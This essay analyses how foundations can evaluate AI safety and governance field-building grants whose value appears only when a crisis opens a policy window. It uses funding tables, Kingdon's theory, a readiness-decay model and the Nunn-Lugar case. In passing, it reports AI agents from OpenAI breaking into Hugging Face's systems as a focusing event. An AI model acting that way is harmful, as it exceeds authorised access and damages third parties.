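# How to evaluate AI safety field-building that pays off only in a crisis

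## What these grants buy and why ordinary evaluation misses their effect

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. AI governance is the part of that effort that works through laws, regulators, company rules and agreements between states. Charitable foundations fund a good deal of both, and much of that work produces something to inspect within a year or two, such as a research paper or a test of a new model. But foundations may also fund people, organisations and draft policies that they expect governments to ignore for years and then, after a serious accident or attack, want within weeks.

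A hypothetical grant made at the start of 2023 pays two lawyers and an engineer for three years to draft a law under which an independent body would investigate AI incidents, much as accident boards investigate plane crashes. No legislature wants such a law. After two years, the foundation's programme officer can see a draft bill, some papers, a list of meetings with legislative staff and perhaps a citation or two. She cannot tell whether any of it matters, because nothing has happened that would put it to use. In November 2026, almost a year after the money ran out, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties in the US Congress are proposing such a board amid a run of technology outages. An evaluator in early 2025 and another in late 2026 would probably reach opposite verdicts on the same work. The second could easily be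 as wrong as the first, since the existence of a bill doesn't show that it came from the grantees' draft.

### Field-building and who pays for it

Field-building means funding the people, organisations, networks and ideas that a line of work needs, rather than one project's result. The careers charity 80,000 Hours defines it a little more narrowly in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, as developing talent and creating infrastructure, with examples ranging from fellowships and university groups to shared offices and career advice. For a funder with a crisis in mind, the useful products are people, institutions and policy ideas.

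Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the area, has made grants of the first two kinds. In 2025 it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses that bring people into AI safety work. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million to the research institute Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Both grants were general support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit, so neither came with a specific deliverable to check. Policy ideas cost far less, a few salaries for a few years, but they depend on the other two. A draft bill is of little use without someone who can explain its details to a committee, and that person needs an employer in the years when no committee is asking.

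The money has grown fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), kept up by a platform that itself makes grants, gives these estimates as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
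| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with a UK and Swedish base | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's fund, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint funding rounds, begun in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
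| Five smaller funders | | about $17M | about $53M |

The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because one fund gives to another. Coefficient's billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is Manifund's estimate, and at the start of November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for what it calls AI resilience. The totals also mix field-building with technical research. The closest thing to a breakdown is Coefficient's statement that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building together. Coefficient clearly wants more new institutions. Its Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, offers founders of AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

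More funding may follow. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion from July 2026, Coefficient's chief executive Alexander Berger put the philanthropic assets tied to OpenAI and Anthropic at perhaps $400 billion and thought donors might plausibly spend 10 per cent of it a year. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replied that giving rates among the wealthy have tended to be 1 or 1.5 per cent. Donors would give $40 billion a year across all causes at Berger's rate but only $4 to $6 billion at Reich's, so neither figure is a safe basis for planning.

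### Policy windows and focusing events

The case for paying people to prepare rests on a theory from political science. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon described three largely independent streams in government (Signé, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe need action. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists develop, whether or not anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream contains elections, appointments, lobbying and the public mood. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which changes that were politically infeasible can pass.

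In the example, the lawyers work entirely in the policy stream. They can improve the draft, but they have little control over whether an AI system causes a public disaster, and not much more over who chairs the relevant committee when it does.

Cairney (2018) stresses in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that attention moves quickly from one issue to the next, while workable proposals for major change take years or decades to develop. Specialists pass a proposal around, object to it, amend it and gradually get used to it, and Kingdon thought this softening had to happen before the window opened. A team that starts writing the day after the accident has missed the time for this softening. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists several of Kingdon's reasons why windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes,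 a key official leaves, or no single alternative emerges. A drafting grant directly addresses only the last of these.

A window is often opened by a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or shock that draws public and official attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term but defined it loosely. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, comes close to meeting this definition. That same month,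 *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a bill to let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported another that would set security standards for companies.

Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. The record that DeLeo and colleagues review is mixed. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy. Single events tend not to open policy windows, and an accumulation of similar experiences does so more often. Signé adds, from Birkland's later work, that an event's effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise around it. This makes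 it harder to separate a grant's effect from outside events, because if preparation helps turn an accident into a window, the number of windows a funder observes depends partly on what funders paid for earlier.

An opportunity to get an issue discussed is also different from an opportunity to get a policy adopted. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation based on theories of the policy process*, a guide to judging advocacy work, says that an issue can reach the agenda when two of Kingdon's three elements come together. Later theorists surveyed by Signé, including Nicole Herweg and colleagues, treat adoption as a second coupling, with its own bargaining, party vote counts and vetoes. Introducing a bill belongs to the first stage, so a funder who counts the 2026 bills as policy change does so too early.

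Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, made the practical version of this point in 1982, in a new introduction to *Capitalism and Freedom*. When a crisis comes, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw his side's job as developing alternatives and keeping them available until they became politically possible. The passage still circulates among think tanks, as Atlas Network's *Is Milton Friedman Running the Show?* (2025) illustrates. How much he and his allies changed policy is still contested.

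Some people reject the premise. The web essay *Having "ideas that are lying around"* sets Friedman's passage beside the economist Bryan Caplan's opposite view, that the public is most receptive to reason when it is calm and things are running smoothly. If Caplan is right, a funder who expects a crisis to prove a grant's worth is waiting for the wrong moment. The essay also quotes Mike Perry, writing about technology policy, who accepts that emergencies produce bad law and concludes that people need their counter-arguments ready before the rush to do something begins. Perry's version seems at least as relevant to AI as Friedman's, and it makes evaluation even harder, because success then means that a bad law didn't pass.

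On either version, the funder is paying for readiness, meaning the ability of people, institutions and ideas to be used well at short notice when a policy window opens. The quiet years are the time between the grant and the opening of that window, during which little or no policy effect is visible.

### Why counts, comparisons and trials fail

Most grant evaluation begins by counting outputs, and field-building produces plenty of them. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. To estimate the effect, it assumes that the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people around 10 per cent more likely to join the field, which comes to nearly 100 careers. It offers the 10 per cent as a cautious guess. At 2 per cent the answer would be about 20 careers and at 40 per cent about 400, and evaluators can't tell which is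 right from the number of people reached. To tell, they would need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant. Coefficient's survey of several hundred people in the field helps somewhat, since over 60 per cent named a specific field-building project as a major influence on their path. But it reached only people who had ended up in the field, and some of them could sincerely name a course as a major influence even if they would have joined without it.

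Funders who judge programmes by counts also put more money into whatever is easy to count. The field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that AI safety programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows in everything else. A funder who ranked programmes by fellows per dollar would not learn whether a legislature could find three competent drafters in a crisis.

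A before-and-after comparison looks for change in the world itself, and here the rarity of the outcome does the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a usable window for the incident law opens with a probability of 10 per cent a year, and that a well-prepared team gets its law through in half of the windows. Such a team has a 5 per cent chance of visible success in any year, and so a chance of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of having nothing to show after two. A worthless team has nothing to show with certainty. A funder who began at even odds between the two should come out of two silent years thinking it 47 per cent likely that the team is good:

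$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9025}{0.5 \times 0.9025 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47$$

She has learned almost nothing. Ten silent years would only lower the figure to 37 per cent, and that generously assumes the good team stays good throughout.

When something finally does change, the before-and-after comparison errs the other way and credits the grant with the effect of the event. The growth of the field is hard to attribute for the same reason. According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did in 2025. Over the same period, language models went from a research topic to a household product. 80,000 Hours attributes the growth partly to that change and partly to field-building, which is surely right, but before-and-after figures can't show how large each part was.

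Other actors use the same policy window. Signé cites research by Khanal and colleagues that describes the big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to influence problems, proposals and politics all at once, and these companies bring drafts of their own. The softening process makes an idea's origin even harder to trace. An idea has done well if dozens of officials and experts have amended it until it feels like common sense, but by then hardly anyone remembers who first wrote it down.

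A funder could in principle run a controlled trial by picking forty state legislatures, paying for a drafting team in twenty chosen by lot, and comparing the results. With the same invented numbers, a window would open in about 41 per cent of the states over five years. If states without a team passed a comparable law in one window out of ten, the funder should expect around four laws in the funded group and one in the other. With groups of twenty, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a third of the time. Even this overstates what the trial could show, because one large AI disaster would open windows in all forty states in the same week, so the trial would really contain a single event. Legislatures also copy each other. DeLeo and colleagues cite evidence that the experience of nearby jurisdictions influences policy change, so a good model bill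 would soon turn up in the unfunded states. Randomising does work for smaller questions, such as whether a course changes what its students do next.

Cairney reports that a determined advocate in a small country or region can sometimes help create a policy window, but in a system like the US federal government even a skilled advocate has to wait for one, like a surfer waiting for a big wave, in Kingdon's image. An evaluator can therefore expect somewhat more evidence per year from a grant in a small jurisdiction. In Washington or Brussels, a team's record may mostly reflect events outside its control.

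### Ready, decayed or never there

Suppose five quiet years have passed. The draft law is on a website, the staff page lists a few names, and no legislature has acted. The team may still be ready, with drafters who would take a call tomorrow, a text that fits current law and current AI systems, and committee staff who know whom to phone. Or it may have been ready once but no longer be, because the drafters took other jobs, their contacts lost elections, and the text was written with the chatbots of 2023 in mind and has no provision for agents that break into another company's computers. Or the team may never have been ready, and may have spent five years writing papers and holding meetings without ever being able to hand a legislator a usable bill.

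None of these teams has a policy record, but the right decision differs for each. A ready team deserves its next salary payment. If a team's capacity has decayed, the funder has to choose between rebuilding it and stopping. A team that never had the capacity should get no more money on the strength of its publications. Grantmakers disagree about how far formal criteria can settle these choices. At the least, someone has to examine the staff, the contacts and the text, because watching the website won't show which kind of team it is.

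Public information can be misleading about whether a funder is still active, as some of the smaller AI safety funds that Manifund tracks show. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have materialised, and the announcement is no longer on its website. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with over $10 million, has named no grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons in 2026, although its website makes it look as inactive as the other two, with no updates or grants posted since the fund was announced in 2023.

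## Estimating a grant's value before any crisis

In early 2023, the programme officer deciding whether to fund the two lawyers and the engineer has no staff, contacts or text to examine, so she has to estimate the grant's value. She can do this with five numbers and a little calculus. All five numbers will be guesses, but writing them down lets her see which ones the decision depends on and gives a later evaluator something to check.

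### The value of being ready for the first window

Suppose policy windows open at random, at an average rate of *h* a year. If *h* = 0.2, a window opens once every five years on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that five years pass without one.

The team is fully ready on the day it finishes its work. Its readiness then decays at a rate *d*, the share lost each year. At *d* = 0.15, half of it is gone after 4.6 years. The funder also discounts future benefits at a rate *r* of 5 per cent a year.

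The other two numbers describe the window. *V* is the dollar value of the good outcome compared with what would happen otherwise. A sound law on investigating AI incidents might be worth $5 billion. *q* is how much a fully ready team raises the probability of that outcome once a window opens, and it is easier to guess in parts. Perhaps there is a 50 per cent chance that legislators who want to act on AI will want an investigation law, a 40 per cent chance that they then work from this team's draft, and a 50 per cent chance that the bill then passes. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent chance that the team's draft leads to a law. But if a comparable law would have passed without the team in four out of five of those cases, *q* is only a fifth of that, or 0.02.

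The expected value is the benefit at each possible opening time, weighted by the chance that the first window opens then:

$$\int_0^\infty \underbrace{h e^{-ht}}_{\text{first window at } t} \cdot \underbrace{e^{-dt}}_{\text{readiness left}} \cdot \underbrace{e^{-rt}}_{\text{discounting}} \cdot\, qV \; dt \;=\; qV \cdot \frac{h}{h+d+r}$$

Here *qV*, the worth of a fully ready team on the day a window opens, is $100 million. If the funder lets readiness decay after the grant, the fraction is 0.2/0.4, or one half, so the grant is worth $50 million. If she pays for enough upkeep to stop the decay, *d* becomes zero, the fraction becomes 0.2/0.25, and the value rises to $80 million.

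Upkeep therefore adds $30 million. She pays for it until the window opens, an expected wait of 1/(*h* + *r*) = 4 years with later years discounted. So upkeep is worth buying if it costs less than $7.5 million a year. Multiplying the value of the decaying readiness, $50 million, by the decay rate is a quicker way to get the same figure.

Three people cost far less than that. If upkeep costs $1 million a year and the other numbers stay the same, it pays for itself as long as *q* is above about 0.27 percentage points. Waiting makes upkeep a worse bargain, because once half the readiness is gone, keeping the other half is worth at most $3.75 million a year, and the salaries probably haven't fallen by half.

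### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one number at a time. The two value columns leave out what the grant and the upkeep cost.

| Change to the base case | Value if readiness decays | Value with full upkeep | Upkeep pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50M | $80M | $7.5M a year |
| A window every 20 years (*h* = 0.05) | $20M | $50M | $3M a year |
| A window every 2 years (*h* = 0.5) | $71M | $91M | $10.7M a year |
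| Slow decay (*d* = 0.05) | $67M | $80M | $3.3M a year |
| Fast decay (*d* = 0.3) | $36M | $80M | $10.9M a year |
| Higher discount rate (*r* = 0.1) | $44M | $67M | $6.7M a year |
| Smaller effect (*q* = 0.002) | $5M | $8M | $0.75M a year |
| Harmful law (*V* = −$5 billion) | −$50M | −$80M | never |

Raising the window rate tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, multiplies the value of decaying readiness by less than four, while raising *q* or *V* tenfold multiplies every value estimate by ten. The larger uncertainty is usually whether the team would make any difference in a crisis, though people who argue about this kind of grant spend a lot of time on when the crisis will come.

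The formula also measures time from the day the team is ready. If drafting takes three years, the first window has a 45 per cent chance of opening before the draft is done. If only the first window counts, the value at the time of the decision falls from $50 million to about $24 million.

Ignoring every window after the first is the opposite error. If each window offered a new $5 billion prize, the grant would be worth $100 million with decay and $400 million with permanent upkeep. Those estimates are surely too high, because a country that has just passed an incident law gains much less from passing another.

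Constant rates are also a simplification. AI incidents may become more frequent as more people hand work to AI agents, and decay happens in steps, since a team of three loses a third of its staff when one person resigns. Half a team may also be useless. If readiness below one half is counted as zero, the value drops only from $50 million to $42 million, because most of it comes from windows in the first few years.

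The most doubtful assumption is that anyone knows *V*, or even whether it is positive. A draft law may create a board that companies capture, or one whose powers a later government abuses. A harmful draft is worth −$50 million if it decays and −$80 million if a foundation maintains it. Suppose a law is more likely to help than harm, with a two-in-three chance of doing $5 billion of good and a one-in-three chance of doing $10 billion of damage. Its expected *V* is still zero, so no spending on readiness is worthwhile. In that case, a review that reliably identified harmful drafts before anyone promoted them would be worth about $33 million. A funder who is unsure whether *V* is positive should pay hostile experts to attack the draft before she pays anyone to maintain it.

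### How often shocks lead to policy change

Nobody has measured *h* and *q* for AI. Studies of other fields help, but most of them count something slightly different from either.

For this model, a window has to mean a decision window, when a government can adopt a policy, rather than the earlier agenda window, Signé's term for the chance to get an issue discussed. Suppose that agenda windows open at a rate of 0.4 a year and that half of them lead to a decision window, so *h* is 0.2. Entering *h* = 0.4 and halving *q* to 0.01 would keep their product the same but lower the result from $50 million to $33 million, because the formula stops at the first agenda window, while a real team whose issue was discussed but went no further can try again at the next one. Signé also reports a revision of the theory by Øvald, in which the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, not a finished proposal.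 If that is usual, rivals have some time to write their own text after the shock, and *q* is smaller for the team that wrote early.

The longest record of the rate comes from company accounts. *Corporate scandals and regulation*, a summary of research by Luzi Hail, Ahmed Tahoun and Clare Wang, covers 26 countries over more than 200 years and identifies more than 2,000 episodes of scandal. Together, the countries had 4.2 episodes of scandal and 2.4 of regulation a year from 1800 to 1969, and 33.1 and 14.7 a year from 1970 to 2015. That is one episode of regulation per country every 11 years in the earlier period and every 21 months in the later one, or an *h* of roughly 0.09 and 0.57. These are crude averages, since scandals were most frequent in the United States, Britain and Japan.

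Dividing 14.7 by 33.1 gives 44 per cent, but this is not the share of scandals that lead to regulation, because one law may respond to several scandals or to none. *Corporate Scandals & Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2017) found that scandals preceded regulation over long periods, but also that more scandals followed regulation, perhaps because new rules create new offences to detect.

The evidence from natural disasters is less encouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had rated their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. Between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, average ratings did not improve more in countries where disasters in the first period had been more frequent or more severe than usual for that country. The correlation was very weak and slightly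 negative. Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile, which had also suffered far heavier losses than usual, reported the second-largest improvement. Swaziland, where disasters had affected fewer people than usual, reported the largest.

Nearly three quarters of the countries reported some improvement. An evaluator who visited only the countries with bad disasters would have found plenty of reform afterwards and probably credited it to the disasters.

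The study has limits as a guide to *q*. Officials wrote the ratings. The disaster database includes any event with ten deaths or a hundred people affected, which is far below what most people would call a shock to the political system. And one new law would barely change an average over 22 activities. So Nohrstedt and colleagues give good reason to doubt that disasters generally improve policy, but they don't show how often an already written bill passes after an exceptional event. *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?* (Ricart Casadevall, 2026), a narrower review of food and fibre production, also found limited evidence of such change. The typical response was to review a policy or move responsibility from one body to another.

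Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed 86 studies in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, and 85 per cent of them found a change in policy output, meaning a new policy instrument or an adjustment to an old one. That figure probably overstates how often crises change policy, because few scholars write about crises that changed nothing, and the review kept only those of its initial 1,388 papers that explicitly analysed the link between a crisis and a change. Comparisons within the sample are more useful. Economic and financial crises most often preceded major changes, while health crises slightly more often led to minor ones. Nobody yet knows which of these an AI crisis would resemble.

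A crisis can also take up the time and money that a reform needs. After storms hit western Europe in 1990, public concern about climate rose in the most exposed countries, but their legislation to cut emissions slowed over the following decade relative to other countries (Galanis et al., 2026). Several of the 14 studies introduced in *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) show something similar inside government. Israeli prime ministers, for example, rarely made last-minute changes to the cabinet's agenda during three national crises, because coalition partners had already bargained over it. In Britain, the output of secondary legislation fell steeply in nearly every policy area after the 2015 election and the Brexit crisis that followed. A team waiting for a chance to get its draft AI reforms adopted may therefore lose that chance to a war or a banking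 panic.

Even when legislators act on the right subject, they may act in the wrong direction. In *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found that a mass shooting in a US state led to about 15 per cent more firearm bills there over the next year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, more laws loosening gun restrictions also passed. The shootings gave both sides a chance to change the law, and the side with the votes used it. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control campaigners to do better in future because they are now better organised and will have specific policies to promote whenever the issue makes news. He is in effect predicting that readiness raises *q*, which is plausible but so far only a prediction.

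The kind of shock matters too. Birkland contrasts the Exxon Valdez spill, whose damage was highly visible, with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were intangible and whose political results were less concrete. Many AI incidents, such as the theft of credentials, will probably be closer to Three Mile Island because they leave little visible damage.

The Hart-Rudman commission fits the theory of readiness almost perfectly. In January 2001 this US commission, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that a direct attack on American soil was "likely over the next quarter-century". The press barely covered the report and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, eight months later, Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal (Tama 2011, *Three Cheers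 for Blue-Ribbon Panels*). The bill led to the creation of the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

By the summer of 2001 the report had achieved little, but an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude that it was worthless. The commission's own forecast would not have helped the evaluator much. If "likely" means slightly better than even odds, the forecast of a likely attack within 25 years implies an *h* of about 0.03, and about a 2 per cent chance of an attack in the first eight months. The attack happened to come before readiness had time to decay.

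The same article contains an example that weighs against preparing early. The 9/11 Commission was created after the attacks and published its proposals in July 2004, nearly three years after them, yet its report still led to that year's overhaul of the intelligence agencies. When a window for reform stays open that long, people can start preparing after the crisis and still be in time. Tama studied more than 50 national security commissions and found that a surprisingly large number influenced important reforms, but he gives no rate. He also measures success by whether a reform passed, which leaves out *V*, such as whether the new department made Americans safer.

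For the incident law, any *h* from 0.1 to 0.5 is defensible. The evidence doesn't support a *q* above a few per cent, and the true figure could be zero.

### What quiet years teach

Say the programme officer gives even odds to *h* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1, and then three years pass without a window. If windows come at the faster rate, a gap that long has a 22 per cent chance of occurring. At the slower rate the chance is 74 per cent. Bayes' rule combines these into a new belief in the faster rate:

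$$\frac{0.5\,e^{-0.5 \times 3}}{0.5\,e^{-0.5 \times 3} + 0.5\,e^{-0.1 \times 3}} \approx 0.23$$

After three uneventful years, her belief in frequent windows should drop from 50 to about 23 per cent. That lowers the value of a fully ready team with no upkeep, averaged over the two rates, from $52 million to $42 million. Decay reduces the value more than this change in belief does. If nobody has paid for upkeep, only 64 per cent of the readiness is left after three years, worth about $27 million.

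If no policy window opened, the grantmaker's opinion of the grantee should barely change, since even an excellent team can't pass a law that no legislator wants. The lack of a window counts slightly against the grantee only because a very good team might have turned some incident into one. If the file records only "no law passed", she can't tell whether there was no window or the team missed one, and these call for different conclusions.

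Missed windows teach surprisingly little too. Suppose that a strong grantee succeeds at a window 10 per cent of the time and a weak one 2 per cent, and that the programme officer starts at even odds between them. A single failure has a 90 per cent chance of happening to the strong team and a 98 per cent chance of happening to the weak one:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.48$$

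One missed window lowers her estimate that the team is strong from 50 to 48 per cent. Ten in a row should lower it only to 30 per cent. Getting it down to 10 per cent would take 26 missed windows, or about 130 years at one window every five years. A single success would raise it from 50 to 83 per cent, because a strong team is five times as likely to succeed as a weak one.

This lopsidedness comes from the low success rate. If strong teams succeeded at half of all windows, one failure would cut her belief to 34 per cent, and she could learn from failures. The evidence on shocks and legislation gives her little reason to expect such a high rate.

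Her starting estimate also matters. If only one team in twenty is strong, a team's success raises the chance that it is strong from 5 to just 21 per cent. A single famous success is therefore weak evidence of a funder's good judgement, particularly if the grant is famous because it succeeded.

### Accepting failure for the sake of a few large successes

With the base-case numbers, the grant has just over a 1 per cent chance of ever changing the outcome, or 2 per cent with full upkeep. Most institutions would find it hard to approve a grant that is 98 per cent likely to achieve nothing, even though with full upkeep it is worth $80 million in expectation, before costs. If the team needs $1 million a year until the window opens, upkeep reduces that value by only about $4 million.

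The standard defence of such grants is hits-based giving, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016 for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The organisation was open to supporting work that is "more than 90% likely to fail", provided the expected value was high enough. Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the total good and make up for many failed projects. If that is true, a funder who requires every grant to have a good chance of success will turn down most of the best ones, choosing a report that is sure to appear over work on a law that probably won't pass.

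The arithmetic behind hits-based giving is sound, and it suits preparation for crises especially well, because the payoff depends on an event that, for most grants, will never happen. But it makes funders hard to hold accountable. A funder who expects 98 grants out of 100 to fail would hardly be surprised if all 100 did. Even if every grant really had a 2 per cent chance of success, and the chances were independent, the probability of no success at all would be 13 per cent. A funder with excellent judgement and one with none could have the same record for decades, and both could describe it as hits-based giving.

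Karnofsky adds that a hits-based funder will sometimes bet against conventional wisdom and some expert opinion. This is reasonable, since a widely admired idea probably has other backers. But it also makes the funder's judgment harder for outsiders to check, because critics have little evidence to cite against a grant if neither failure nor expert disapproval counts for much.

A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposes counting the hits and offers $1,500 to whoever does the study. It describes hits-based giving as an approach in which 90 per cent of grants have zero impact, whereas Karnofsky said only that the organisation was willing to take such odds. Counting is an obvious test, and it should work well for grants with results after five years. But if each grant has a 1 or 2 per cent chance of succeeding, and the opportunities to succeed come years apart, the count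 would be close to zero for a long time, however good the funder was.

Large values of *V* make the problem worse. Suppose the three-year drafting grant costs $1.5 million, readiness decays afterward, and only the first window counts, which may open during the drafting. The grant is then worth about $24 million in the base case. At *V* = $5 billion, it breaks even if *q* is about 0.0013, which nobody can distinguish from zero. If someone objects that even this *q* is too high, the funder can raise *V* to $50 billion, and the grant breaks even at about 0.00013. If nearly every application passes this test, the test doesn't help the funder choose between them. Breaking even is also the wrong test because the money has other uses. If the funder's next-best grant returns ten dollars of benefit for each dollar spent, the drafting grant needs a *q* of about 0.013 to match it.

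When a foundation scores a hundred proposals with noisy guesses at *q* and funds the top ten, it tends to select the ones whose *q* it overestimated. The noisier the guesses, the more it should adjust each one towards the average for proposals of that type.

This does not refute hits-based giving, but a funder can use it as a defence only if they said in advance what would count as failure other than the absence of a law. In 2023, for example, the programme officer could have written that she put *q* at 0.02 because she expected the team to produce, by the end of 2024, a draft that a legislature's own lawyers would accept as a starting point. If the lawyers then found the draft unusable, she would have lost the reason for her estimate, and the low probability of a crisis would not explain the failure.

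## Nuclear security: a decade of grants before the Soviet collapse

The Nunn-Lugar Act of December 1991 is probably the best-known case in which foundations funded experts for years and those experts then helped shape a law in a crisis. Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the Act. It let the US Defense Department pay for securing and destroying nuclear and other weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. Two foundations claim some of the credit. The Carnegie Corporation of New York traces the Act to a report by experts it had funded. The MacArthur Foundation, which has since left the field, writes that evidence from studies it supported helped win the votes.

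The historian Benjamin Soskis examined such claims for Open Philanthropy in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), comparing published accounts of how the Act came about. Open Philanthropy also paid the historian Paul Rubinson for a case study of nuclear philanthropy, one of a dozen or so histories listed in its *History of Philanthropy*. A funder has some interest in finding that funders matter, but the bigger problem is that most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Their memoirs are more reliable about who met whom than about whose idea the Act was.

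### The working groups and the money

American and Soviet scientists had been meeting informally since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarised Rubinson's survey of the historical literature on them. Historians connect the conferences especially with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and people closely involved in the negotiations gave the conferences direct credit. The American branch put its needs for 1963 at $50,000, about $410,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it managed on roughly half that. If the conferences contributed anything substantial to either treaty, they were very cheap. Karnofsky was impressed, but he cautioned that he had read a survey of the literature, not a detailed test of the claims. He also found it hard to imagine a 2019 equivalent struggling to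 raise so little.

David Hamburg, a psychiatrist, helped organise a Pugwash meeting on crisis prevention in 1978. In 1982 he became president of the Carnegie Corporation. The foundation launched a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983, which he built up with Jane Wales, an arms-control specialist. The programme paid for research on arms control and US-Soviet relations, and for joint working groups with Soviet scholars. The group on crisis prevention met twice a year, once in each country, and younger scholars travelled back and forth between meetings to prepare. Hamburg also got to know the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who later introduced him to Mikhail Gorbachev.

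In Washington, Carnegie and the smaller W. Alton Jones Foundation paid for a series of dinners where their grantees discussed security with officials and legislators. Carnegie and MacArthur supported the Aspen Institute's week-long seminars for members of Congress. Eventually Hamburg, Nunn and Lugar formed a steering committee on the prevention of proliferation with William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution. The five met regularly to discuss how the United States could limit the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

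The surviving figures don't give a total cost. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Doomsday Diverted* (2015) puts the foundation's spending on Soviet and Russian projects during the 1980s and 1990s at about $120 million, but does not say how much came before the Act. MacArthur began its peace and security programme in 1984 and gave $133 million to 655 recipients in the first seven years. Brookings received seven MacArthur grants between December 1984 and December 1989. The last, $5 million over five years, paid for much of the work on "cooperative security", the idea that the two countries should secure and reduce their arsenals together and in the open.

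The spending began even earlier, in 1973, when the Ford Foundation gave Harvard $3 million for a new centre on science and international affairs. It did so because the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that nobody would replace the ageing generation of arms-control experts. In 1991 the centre produced the report on which Carnegie bases its claim. The Act cost philanthropy between the price of one study and well over $100 million, depending on how far back an evaluator counts.

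### From the coup to the vote

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners held Gorbachev, by then president, under house arrest for three days before their coup collapsed. Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest shortly afterwards. He accepted an invitation to Moscow, met Gorbachev, and came home convinced that control over thousands of nuclear weapons might break down.

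Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion of humanitarian aid to the Soviet Union. The two men merged their plans into one amendment to the annual defence bill. It covered humanitarian aid, the transport, storage and dismantling of weapons, the conversion of arms factories, and housing for discharged missile officers. The White House gave it little support, and polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union. Some senators told Nunn they couldn't defend it in a one-minute sound bite. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the amendment on 13 November.

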